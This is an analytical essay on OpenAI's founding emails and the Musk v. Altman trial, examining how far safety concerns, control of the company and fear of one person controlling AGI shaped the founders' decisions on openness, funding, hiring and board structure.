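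If safe AI is harder to build, a careful lab will tend to lose to a careless one, which is also a problem for OpenAI's founding plan. OpenAI could be both first and safe only with a large head start. Sutskever could have made this safety argument for the "overwhelming hardware advantage" he asked for in 2017, but he argued only from how AI research had progressed and what Google already had.

Musk replied only "Yup", five minutes after Sutskever's email and just under an hour after Hassabis's. It isn't clear whether he was agreeing about hard takeoffs, about becoming less open later, or about publishing for now to attract staff. The thread contains no reply to Hassabis.

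In March 2024 OpenAI published the exchange as a defense against Musk's complaint that it had become a closed company. Fortune (2024) reported that the emails showed Musk signing off on not open-sourcing AGI. This defense needed only Sutskever's conclusion and Musk's "Yup", not the reasoning about a hard takeoff.

The email had some effect on what OpenAI told the public. In the *Wired* answers, Brockman said that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. This matches Sutskever's plan, except that Brockman justified early openness by what would most benefit the world rather than by recruitment.

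Besides danger, the founders had commercial reasons for accepting closed research. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak with him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that all closed-source AI was wrong. He planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with people keeping things proprietary and might earn revenue itself one day. In January 2018 Karpathy warned Musk that open research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. By the time OpenAI did publish less, it had these commercial reasons as well as Sutskever's, and it is impossible to tell from the emails which counted for more.

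### The safety team and the token sale

On January 21, 2018, Altman passed on the safety team's unexplained worries about the ICO. He planned to talk to the whole staff the next day because he thought it important to get their support, and to stress that they must keep the plan confidential.

In a later note, Zilis calls the scheme an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". Buyers would have held claims on OpenAI's future computing power. One of the team's fears may have been owing that power to strangers, which might well worry a safety researcher, but this is a guess.

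The founders dropped the ICO plan. After Musk opposed it on January 31, Brockman replied that evening that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking" and that Altman was already working on a way to raise money without a public offering. By March 25, Zilis was reporting that the ICO was off and that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the stake. She confirmed a month later that there would be no ICO. At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that some cryptocurrencies have merit "but most of them are scams" (Fortune, 2026).

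This is the closest the archive comes to a case of safety staff changing a major decision. They objected, and within ten days the founders were moving away from the plan. Brockman's remark about the founders' own thinking is consistent with the staff having influenced them. But the only reason anyone put in writing was Musk's, about credibility, and his refusal would probably have ended the plan anyway.

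### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

On January 31, 2018, Brockman wrote a long email answering Musk's claim that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He mostly argued for expansion, with custom hardware, a huge data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. But under the heading "Moral high ground", he told Musk that OpenAI must put increasing effort into the "safety/control problem", because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI should make clear that it wanted to build AGI safely and would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

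On this view, winning is worth something only if people survive it, so a lab should sometimes accept losing, because a rival's safe AGI is better than its own unsafe one. Brockman called this a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. This was a large concession, because four months earlier he and Sutskever had written that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and now he was saying that some outcomes would be worse than losing to a rival like that. He also recognized that trying to be first can itself be the danger, which Altman's first email did not.

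Brockman's sincerity is harder to judge. He introduced the passage by calling the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and presented the safety work as one way to keep it. He also wrote that OpenAI needed to "communicate" its refusal to race, which is partly a point about image. But the sentence about everyone dying gives a reason for safety work that would hold even if nobody outside the lab heard of it. He probably believed both reasons, and we can't separate them from this email alone.

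Brockman also contrasted real safety work with "the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". The "you" is Musk, who had evidently complained to him that other labs' safety efforts were a pretense. This is one of the few places where we can see that a private conversation about safety took place but is missing from the archive.

In the same email, Brockman said he believed OpenAI was "uniquely" on track to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, that is, by January 2021. He named no method and no test for success, and "broad strokes" could describe quite modest progress. Even so, the forecast looks badly wrong. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, more than five years after the deadline, Altman gave safety and alignment work as the reason OpenAI would not list its shares that year.

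The lab had made this kind of mistake before. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool an AI system. Researchers were still working on the problem years later.

An overoptimistic forecast like Brockman's matters for safety because it makes racing look less dangerous. He expected the control problem to be mostly solved by 2021, and he said he could persuade reputable people to take seriously a timescale of up to ten years for AGI. If both are right, building faster would add little risk. He could therefore refuse to race to the wire and ask for an enormous expansion in the same email without contradicting himself.

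Musk's next message, sent a few hours later, ignored all of this. He forwarded Karpathy's analysis of computing costs and said that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google. The draft of OpenAI's Charter that Altman sent Musk in April included a public promise similar to Brockman's refusal to race.

### Worries that AGI was getting closer

Zilis treated fast progress as a danger in two messages to Musk in early 2018. In February, after Musk had told the others that he was leaving the board, she texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She called it "fundamentally irresponsible" not to look for a way to do that. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis meaningfully, and they agreed to talk by phone that evening.

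Zilis's proposal to slow the leader goes against the starting point of Altman's first email, in which he went straight from the claim that nobody could stop AI to the idea of building it first. She didn't say what would go wrong if Hassabis succeeded. She could have meant that the system would be beyond anyone's control or that Hassabis himself would have too much power. The second seems more likely because she focused on one man.

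On April 23 Zilis told Musk, citing Altman, that OpenAI's system for five-a-side Dota was improving so sharply that it was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. The staff's worry reached Musk thirdhand, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what they said. They probably thought they would have less time to make AGI safe. Some of them may also have worried that if OpenAI's methods worked this well, Google's would work better.

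No one in the email proposes doing anything about the worry. Zilis listed it among technical news, just before a prediction that OpenAI would soon beat another video game. Earlier in the email, she reported that Altman wanted to move on a first round of investment within four to six weeks. The archive has no reply from Musk.

### Methods, odds and reasons to stop

Apart from the line about adversarial examples, no one in the archive tells Musk about a technique or experiment meant to make AI safer, or about an attempt that failed. The lab's tax return for 2016, another trial exhibit, lists building the safety team among its accomplishments, but Sutskever's updates to Musk in the summer of 2017 covered computing, video games and robot hands. The archive's clearest description of misalignment, "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator", comes from a public announcement that Altman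 drafted in March 2019.

No one gave a figure for the chance that AI would kill people or escape control, though Zilis's "very low probability of a good future" came closest. The founders did put numbers on other things. Musk thought in 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without drastic change at 0%, "Not 1%". The argument for founding the lab was therefore incomplete. Whether to join a race against Google depends on how much worse a Google victory would be and how much danger another competitor adds, and the founders never compared the two, even roughly.

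The founders were also vague about when they would stop. Altman's bylaw would have applied to dangerous releases, but he didn't define dangerous. Sutskever wanted to publish less as AI got closer, but didn't say how close it had to be. Brockman refused to keep racing until the last moment, but didn't say when the race should end. The Charter draft has a definite condition for stopping, but it depends on another lab's progress. No message in the archive describes a result in OpenAI's own systems that would make the founders halt their work.

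## Fear of one person controlling AI

The founders never described a result in their own systems that would make them stop, but they had firm views about who should not control AGI. In February 2016 Musk dreaded a victory for DeepMind and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he was asking for much the same power. Their fear of an "AGI dictatorship" led to the angriest exchange in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The dispute could be read as safety reasoning or as a fight over who would be in charge.

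There is a good case for calling this fear safety reasoning. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and every dictator eventually dies. An AGI that did the soldiers' and officials' work would remove the chance of refusal, and it could keep serving whoever inherited it. Rivals might also be unable to catch up. Stuart Russell told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. If he is right, giving the wrong person control of the first AGI could be as hard to undo as giving it the wrong goals.

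A dictator would need an AI that obeys, so someone who fears an AGI dictatorship is assuming that a company's owner can control the AI it builds, which alignment researchers doubt. A founder who wanted the top job for himself would also have good reason to warn about a rival's power.

Control of the company could still affect alignment, because a chief executive whom nobody can overrule can launch a system that the safety staff think isn't ready. A board with the power to overrule him might stop the launch. Nobody made that argument in the released messages from the 2017 talks. Sutskever and Brockman came closest when they called Altman "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk, but they didn't say what he had talked Musk out of.

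Sutskever did connect company structure with alignment on a call with Musk and Brockman that September. In notes from the call, which OpenAI published in 2026, he suggests that the mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means existential risk, and "friendly" is an older word for aligned. He preferred a new company beholden to that mission over an ordinary corporation, which he thought was less beholden to it. Musk agreed that this sounded better and soon asked whether anyone had a preference about the name.

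Altman named both dangers together only years later, in a public blog post from February 2023. Hagy (2023) quotes the post, in which Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do grievous harm to the world, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. He was right to list them separately. Fear of a dictatorship is a reason based on a danger from AI, but it isn't evidence that the writer was thinking about alignment. Readers have to judge from the writer's behavior whether it was his real reason.

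### The "non-negotiable"

Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3 when the founders met in late August 2017 to discuss the for-profit company. Brockman testified that he saw the cars as a way to butter them up while Musk and Altman competed for their support, according to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Zilis that month, and on August 28 she sent Musk seven questions they still wanted answered. They wanted to know how much time he would spend on the company and how they would divide the shares. They would accept him having more control only if he put in more time. Their one firm condition, which Zilis called "*The* non-negotiable", was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they could accept Musk having near full control for two or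 three years if he worked five to ten hours a week and the others could overrule him in extreme cases.

The offer to give Musk two or three years of near full control was consistent with the fear of a dictatorship only if AGI was further away than that, as Sutskever forecast. In July he had told Musk that the lab might have enough computing power for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four more. Musk's control would have ended around 2020, and by this forecast AGI would have arrived in about 2023 at the earliest. The offer therefore relied heavily on one researcher's forecast.

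Musk replied seven minutes after Zilis sent the notes. "This is very annoying", he wrote, and he told her to encourage Brockman and Sutskever to start a company. He may have been refusing to give up control, but the notes also included requests for larger stakes for the two men, more shares for the staff and more of Musk's time, and he didn't say which request annoyed him.

### Four seats out of seven

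Zilis and Brockman were still trying to understand Musk's terms when they texted each other on September 4. As Zilis understood the proposal, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger, and the board would hold all the power. One of them added that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the shares. (The archive's compiler attributes that text to Brockman, and OpenAI attributes it to Zilis.)

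Early on September 13 Musk emailed his own version to Sutskever. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each, and Musk would appoint four directors, "not three". He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he said this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve people, or to sixteen if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. Assuming that his appointees voted with him, the shares of the vote would have been:

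| Directors | Musk's four seats | Musk's four plus the other founders' three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 44% |

Musk described only the last row. With sixteen directors, he wrote, "we would have 7/16 votes" and he would have 25% influence, which was his "min comfort level". By writing "we", he assumed that the other three would side with him. Even then they would not have had a majority, which would have been a real limit on his power. He accepted that if everyone else on the board was against them, "we should probably lose".

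The plan's weak point was how the board would grow from seven directors to sixteen. Musk's rules required all but one of the existing directors to approve a new one, so any two could block a candidate. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, so his majority would have lasted until he chose to give it up. The same rule applied to removing directors, which would have protected his appointees. Two of the other founders could also have blocked a candidate, so Musk couldn't have filled the new seats with his friends. But if each side had blocked the other's candidates, the board would have stayed at seven and Musk would have kept his majority.

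This is also why it matters whether Musk would have had three seats or four. If the other founders had three, three for Musk would have meant a tie, and Zilis had asked Brockman whether a tie meant no action. A fourth seat would have given Musk a majority.

Musk's shares might have mattered too. Brockman wondered when, if ever, the company would move to a traditional board. Shareholders normally elect directors, so if that change had come while Musk still owned more than half the shares, he could probably have chosen most of the board again, however large it had become.

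None of this proves that Musk meant to keep control. He wrote the email at 12:40 a.m., said he was "super tired", and thought the details would hardly matter because, in his experience, boards of good, smart people were reasonable. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that other shareholders would eventually have diluted his position, as they did at Tesla, where his stake fell from a majority to about 15%. The Tesla example is not reassuring, because Musk still runs the company. OpenAI answered that it had no assurance he would give up his majority. The email supports OpenAI on this point, because Musk stated only an intention, and his voting rule would have let him change his mind.

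### "Honest Thoughts"

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On September 19 they were considering a "final commitment" that involved a non-solicit agreement, which would normally bar a departing founder from recruiting former colleagues. The next day, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed for himself and Brockman, saying they now thought they had made a mistake.

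They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but this no longer reassured them because of how he had negotiated. For instance, he had told them that he hated being a chief executive but had to be one so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared that he would keep absolute control as AGI got closer, even if he didn't intend to in 2017.

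Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than anyone in it once it was on track to AGI. The non-solicit agreement, which they didn't mention, would weaken the threat of leaving further, since they would have to go without their colleagues.

Musk was worried that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and so were they. Their main argument was that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when some other structure would avoid the possibility. This is a good argument, and it didn't require a low opinion of Musk, since it would apply to anyone in his position. But they didn't describe the other structure, and the hard part was designing one that could also raise billions of dollars.

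They were less specific about Altman. They hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment during the talks, because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

The email is more believable because of what they admitted about themselves. They had let the prospect of "financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions, and they hadn't pushed on control because their equity seemed good enough. They had been ready to sweep the question of who would control AGI "under the rug" while Altman "stood his ground". People who invent a noble reason for a power struggle don't usually volunteer that money had kept them quiet until the day before. They also wrote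 that they had not been seriously considering what would happen if they succeeded, because it had seemed "so hubristic", which is startling given that they had spent almost two years running a lab meant to build AGI safely.

Better evidence of their sincerity comes from Musk's side. That month Zilis wrote to Birchall, Musk's money manager, that she and Birchall could "argue that's stupid all we want" but that Brockman and Sutskever were "holding firm". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, explain that the two men didn't want Musk, or anyone, to have control. Zilis thought their objection was a nuisance and wasn't trying to make it sound noble, but she still reported that they meant it.

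Musk replied to "Honest Thoughts" at 2:17:03, nine minutes after Sutskever sent it, according to the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He began, "Guys, I've had enough." He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. He didn't mention dictatorship. At 3:08 he added that his earlier offer was no longer on the table. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

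Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes Musk as saying in court that the co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". It also reports him saying that they really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible. He had some grounds for both claims. A week before "Honest Thoughts", he had told them he had "a really good feeling" about the talks, and in August they had asked for more equity.

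By September 20, though, Brockman and Sutskever were offering to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would work with them on other terms. Holding out was also risky. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld funding during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman had to cover the shortfall. If they had only wanted money, accepting the deal on offer would have been an easier way to get it.

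### Would they accept the same limit?

Whether a writer would accept the limit he wants to put on someone else helps distinguish fear of concentrated power from competition for it. A writer who would accept it is probably worried about anyone having that much power, while one who wouldn't is worried about a particular person or wants the power himself.

The test has two weaknesses. Accepting a limit is no sacrifice for someone who had no chance of getting the power anyway. And someone who fails the test may still be sincere, because he may believe he is the safest person to be in charge.

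Musk's actions were mostly inconsistent with a fear of one person controlling AI. His April 2016 statement for the *New York Times* opposed control of AI by "any one company or person", but seventeen months later he asked for initial control of a company that might build AGI. He did agree to hold only a quarter of the votes eventually, which counts in his favor, but he kept the power to decide when that would happen. After the talks collapsed, according to OpenAI, Zilis said that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla.

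Musk's side also treated the problem with DeepMind as a matter of character. Zilis suggested hiring Hassabis, whom she thought "just amoral" rather than immoral, as one option for Tesla's AI work. She suggested that spending time around Musk might force him to think about humanity more. This makes sense if the danger is the wrong man controlling AGI, but it doesn't address the danger of any one man controlling it.

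Musk told the jury he had wanted a majority because he "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction" and was providing most of the capital, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. He may well have believed the first reason, but Hassabis could have said the same about DeepMind, so it can't explain why Musk was entitled to control and Hassabis wasn't. Musk said he didn't recall the discussion about who would have been chief executive.

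Altman testified on May 12, 2026 that Musk had initially suggested taking 90 percent of the equity, and that the figure later "softened" but was always a majority, according to Arab News' *Musk 'wanted 90 percent' of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. Musk said he wanted control only in the early days, but he wouldn't sign a contract saying so. ABC7 News reported that Altman doubted Musk would ever step back, because in Altman's experience with startups, the leader of a successful company rarely gives up power.

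Altman also described a "particularly hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. In the version that Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes, Musk said "something like" he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe he should pass control to his children.

If Musk said that, he was describing how an AGI dictatorship could become permanent, with control passing down a family after the founder's death, though he may have meant only that his heirs would inherit his shares. Altman was recalling a conversation from more than eight years earlier and didn't claim to quote it exactly. OpenAI had told the same story in January, but it was a defendant preparing for trial, so its account isn't independent support. Musk doesn't seem to have answered the claim publicly. Even on the mildest interpretation,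 the founders were negotiating over control of AGI with someone who hadn't yet worked out what would happen to that control after his death.

Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, had already questioned whether Musk applied his concern about control to himself. In his opening statement, Savitt said that Musk had supported a for-profit "so long as he was in control", according to The Next Web. In cross-examination, he suggested that Musk worried most about safety when others were in charge, and asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Axios reported that Musk replied that the company couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit.

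Savitt then asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", but not to for-profit AI companies in general.

Musk's admission about xAI was honest, but it weakens his argument. If making a profit is enough to make OpenAI unsafe, he should be just as worried about profit at his own company. His objection to converting a nonprofit is about fairness to donors, and a converted company isn't obviously more dangerous than one that sought profit from the start.

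Savitt's suggestion goes too far, though. Musk's "existential threat" email dates from November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, so he was already worried before he lost control. Most people also worry more about others having power than about having it themselves, because they know their own intentions and have to guess at everyone else's.

Sutskever and Brockman applied the concern more consistently. They put the limit in general terms, offered to let others fire them, and questioned Altman's motives in the same email as Musk's. But neither of them was a candidate to run the company alone, so they had little to lose from a rule against one-person control. Personal feeling also played a part. By November Brockman was writing in his journal about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy combined the principle and the feeling in her closing argument, saying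 that the founders had refused to turn the keys over to "any one person, especially Elon Musk", as quoted in KTVU's *Live updates*.

Altman is the hardest to judge because he stood to gain most if Musk lost. Musk testified that Altman supported his proposal at first and then convinced the other two to oppose it. "Honest Thoughts" gives this some support, since it credits Altman with holding out over control before its writers did. Altman was also competing to be chief executive, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested he had a "fixation" with the title. Altman explained, "I was thinking about running for governor at the time" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That helps explain the question about his political goals, and it suggests he wanted the title partly for reasons unrelated to AGI.

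Other evidence suggests Altman meant what he said about control. Jurors saw an email in which he wrote that he desperately wanted things to work with Musk but didn't think "any one person should have control of the world's first AGI". According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he was open to letting Musk have control up to a certain milestone. If Altman had only wanted to keep Musk out, he would have had no reason to consider that. His 2015 plan also made him one of five people deciding how to use the technology, with no special vote.

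The real test of the limit on Altman himself came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him. Former directors testified that the reasons included his resistance to board oversight. He returned five days later, after employees protested. In court, Molo pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board. On a podcast in 2024, Altman said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. When Savitt questioned him again at the trial, Altman pointed out that the outgoing directors had themselves rehired him and appointed their successors.

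So Altman accepted the limit on paper, and it failed the one time the board tried to use it. He deserves some credit for admitting this, though he did so after he had won. Molo also asked him whether he would ever fire himself as chief executive. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman replied, "I have no current plans to do so", and added that he had never thought about it before.

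## Money, talent and competition with Google

The founders wrote more about who would own and run the lab than about any other single subject. But staff, computing power, fundraising and Google together took up even more of their correspondence. Here are the 85 messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sorted by the main subject of each thread:

| Main subject of the thread | Messages | Mention safety or danger | Reason from it |
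| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form, ownership and control | 33 (39%) | 5 | 4 |
| Computing power and research progress | 19 (22%) | 1 | 0 |
| Hiring and pay | 13 (15%) | 0 | 0 |
| Fundraising and falling behind Google | 11 (13%) | 4 | 1 |
| Openness, and public statements about AI | 9 (11%) | 6 | 5 |

The sorting is rough because some threads fit two rows. The December 2015 drafts of the founding announcement count as hiring because Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". But moving a few threads wouldn't change the main result. Of the 85 messages, 43 are about computing, hiring or funding, and only one of those, Brockman's long email of January 31, 2018, gives a danger from AI as a reason for anything. Google, DeepMind or Hassabis is named in 19 of the 85.

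An email about chips or salaries isn't by itself evidence that a founder was indifferent to safety, because a founder can raise money for the sake of safety without mentioning it. A useful test is whether someone who only wanted to beat Google would have written the same email.

### Hiring and pay

In October 2015 Altman suggested that Musk start by committing $100 million, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later Musk thought that figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He eventually gave $38 million.

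On December 11, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to all of its new staff the next day. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone wavering. An hour after his first message, Altman reported that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

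Neither man said what the right thing was. It could have meant building AI safely, sharing it widely, or just not working for Google. The recruits also had other reasons to come. *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reported that one of them, Diederik Kingma, wrote that the environment would be special and that "Elon's involvement is awesome".

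In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay. The founding staff were getting $275,000 a year plus 0.25% of YC stock. He was offering new hires $175,000 and a $125,000 bonus, which they could take in cash or in YC or SpaceX stock. Rivals paid far more. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman wanted to hire, $765,000, mostly in stock. Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch $800,000 and had verbally offered another recruit about $1.25 million.

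Goodfellow or Tulloch would have given up more than 60% of his pay by taking the standard offer. The founding staff had a better deal because they got 0.25% of YC on top of their salaries. Brockman valued 0.12% at $125,000, so their stake was worth about $260,000, though they would have had to wait about eight years to sell it.

Brockman asked Musk whether to tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to take the pay cut. That would have helped a lab that wanted people who cared about its mission to select them. Musk replied "Let's go higher" and said he would pay whatever it took to get the best people. He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

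The pay thread therefore ends with the aim of keeping DeepMind from gaining too much power. But that aim had no visible effect on whom Brockman and Musk tried to hire or on what terms. Someone who only wanted to beat Google would also have bid for top researchers. In these messages, neither man asked whether a candidate would be careful or proposed hiring anyone to work on safety.

Musk also took people away from the lab. According to OpenAI, he asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving program, and Sutskever, Brockman and Karpathy spent significant time on it. That June he hired Karpathy for Tesla. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", he wrote, "but it had to be done". In October he told a co-founder of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had no problem with recruiting people from OpenAI.

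He had fallen out with his partners by October, which might explain the last of these. But in June he was still OpenAI's main funder. If he thought OpenAI was the best defense against DeepMind, he was weakening OpenAI to help a carmaker.

### Computing power

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing power for $10 million over three years. OpenAI would also evaluate Microsoft's AI tools and "evangelize" them to other researchers. Musk told Altman that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within days Microsoft dropped the marketing duties and agreed that either side could leave at any time. Musk accepted, provided that Microsoft didn't make much of the deal in its advertising. He said it would be worth "way more than $50M" not to look like Microsoft's marketing tool.

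Musk wanted the freedom to leave so that the lab would look independent, which he thought was worth more than $50 million. Nobody in the archive put a dollar figure on safety, though the freedom to leave might have mattered for that too, because a lab that owes its supplier nothing can slow down without breaking a contract.

OpenAI later accepted much tighter terms. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a share of profits worth up to $20 billion. It also became OpenAI's only cloud supplier and got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. These details come from FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, the January 2026 order in which Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial.

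In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the graphics chips that labs use to train AI, within one or two months. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to ensure computing power was "not a constraint". That month Brockman thanked Musk for asking Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for access to 10,000 GPUs, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026). The immediate aim was to beat human players at the video game Dota. Sutskever thought the method used to train the Dota player, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other, was a key path to AGI.

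His July 12 email, "The business of building AGI", set out the larger plan. He argued that the basic ideas behind neural networks had been right for decades and had only lacked fast enough hardware. Given enough of it, researchers would find the right algorithms. He then listed four things that OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI":

- the best AI results in the field each year
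- 5,000 GPUs instead of 600, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million a year to run them
- a staff of 200 by January 2020, up from 55
- an "overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 GPUs, twenty times as many as he was asking for. The GPUs he wanted would not have put OpenAI ahead on their own, which is why he also wanted the exclusive deal with Cerebras. He expected hardware spending to rise exponentially, though he thought the total needed for AGI would be less than $10 billion.

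None of the four requirements is safety work. Sutskever didn't say how many of the 200 staff would study how to control an AGI, or how much of the computing power they would get. Cost can't have been the reason for the omission, because at the salaries Brockman was offering, ten safety researchers would have cost about $3 million a year, far less than the chips.

A forecast in the same email makes the omission more surprising. Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". An AGI that appears overnight is close to the hard takeoff he had discussed in January 2016. Someone worried about it would want to decide in advance who could start such an experiment, what the system could connect to, and how to shut it down. Sutskever mentioned none of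 this. He was asking for money, and he may have discussed precautions with his colleagues, but the list was supposed to cover what building safe AGI required.

He wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", but he didn't say which conditions he would set. He might have written this because he wanted to make AGI safe, or because he wanted to be remembered for building it.

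On July 21 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He thought China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, with the date marked "when: ??".

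This exchange comes closer to safety reasoning than most of the messages about computing. Theft by a foreign government is a real danger if the stolen technology is powerful enough, and a government project could protect it better than a startup. But neither man said what China might do with the technology. It's also unclear how becoming a for-profit company would help. More money could produce a bigger lead, but that would also give a thief more to steal. The visible text doesn't show whether the final stage was meant to put dangerous technology under public control or just to pay for something too expensive for investors.

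### Falling behind Google

In December 2016, within a year of OpenAI's launch, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because the "sense of urgency is not as high". Someone who feared a rushed and careless AGI might have seen less urgency as an advantage.

Musk's January 2018 verdict that OpenAI faced "certain failure" came 42 minutes after Karpathy sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. By OpenAI's account, Musk had congratulated the others on a successful fundraising round about two weeks earlier. He had also agreed to a token sale to raise $10 billion and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem.

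Late that evening Karpathy sent Musk a longer analysis. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and he guessed that the figure had since doubled. Google's parent company was earning about $20 billion a year, so it could easily afford this, while OpenAI was "burning cash". OpenAI could become a for-profit company, but building a product would take researchers away from their work, and investors might exert "too much pressure in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, sell self-driving cars within two or three years, and spend the proceeds on AI.

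Karpathy's remark about investors was probably about pressure to do commercial work, because he had just complained that a product would distract from research. It could instead be a worry about safety, since investors who want a quick return might well rush out a dangerous system.

Musk agreed with him and wrote that even with Tesla's money, the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" was small but not zero. The word "counterweight" suggests that he wanted to limit Google's power as well as to win. But he didn't say what Google would do without a counterweight, and his proposal would have put the counterweight inside a company he ran.

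Altman was looking elsewhere for money in March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, and told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to bring researchers together so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back", according to FindLaw. Scott had no part in the founders' quarrel, so his surprise is useful evidence of how the nonprofit looked to an informed outsider. But he was surprised by the secrecy and the profit, and didn't mention safety either.

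That December Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. The founders had set up OpenAI to keep Google from getting to AGI first, yet it had been renting Google's computers. Renting may have been sensible because it is quicker than building, but it gave Google revenue and a way to cut OpenAI off. No one in the archive comments on the arrangement.

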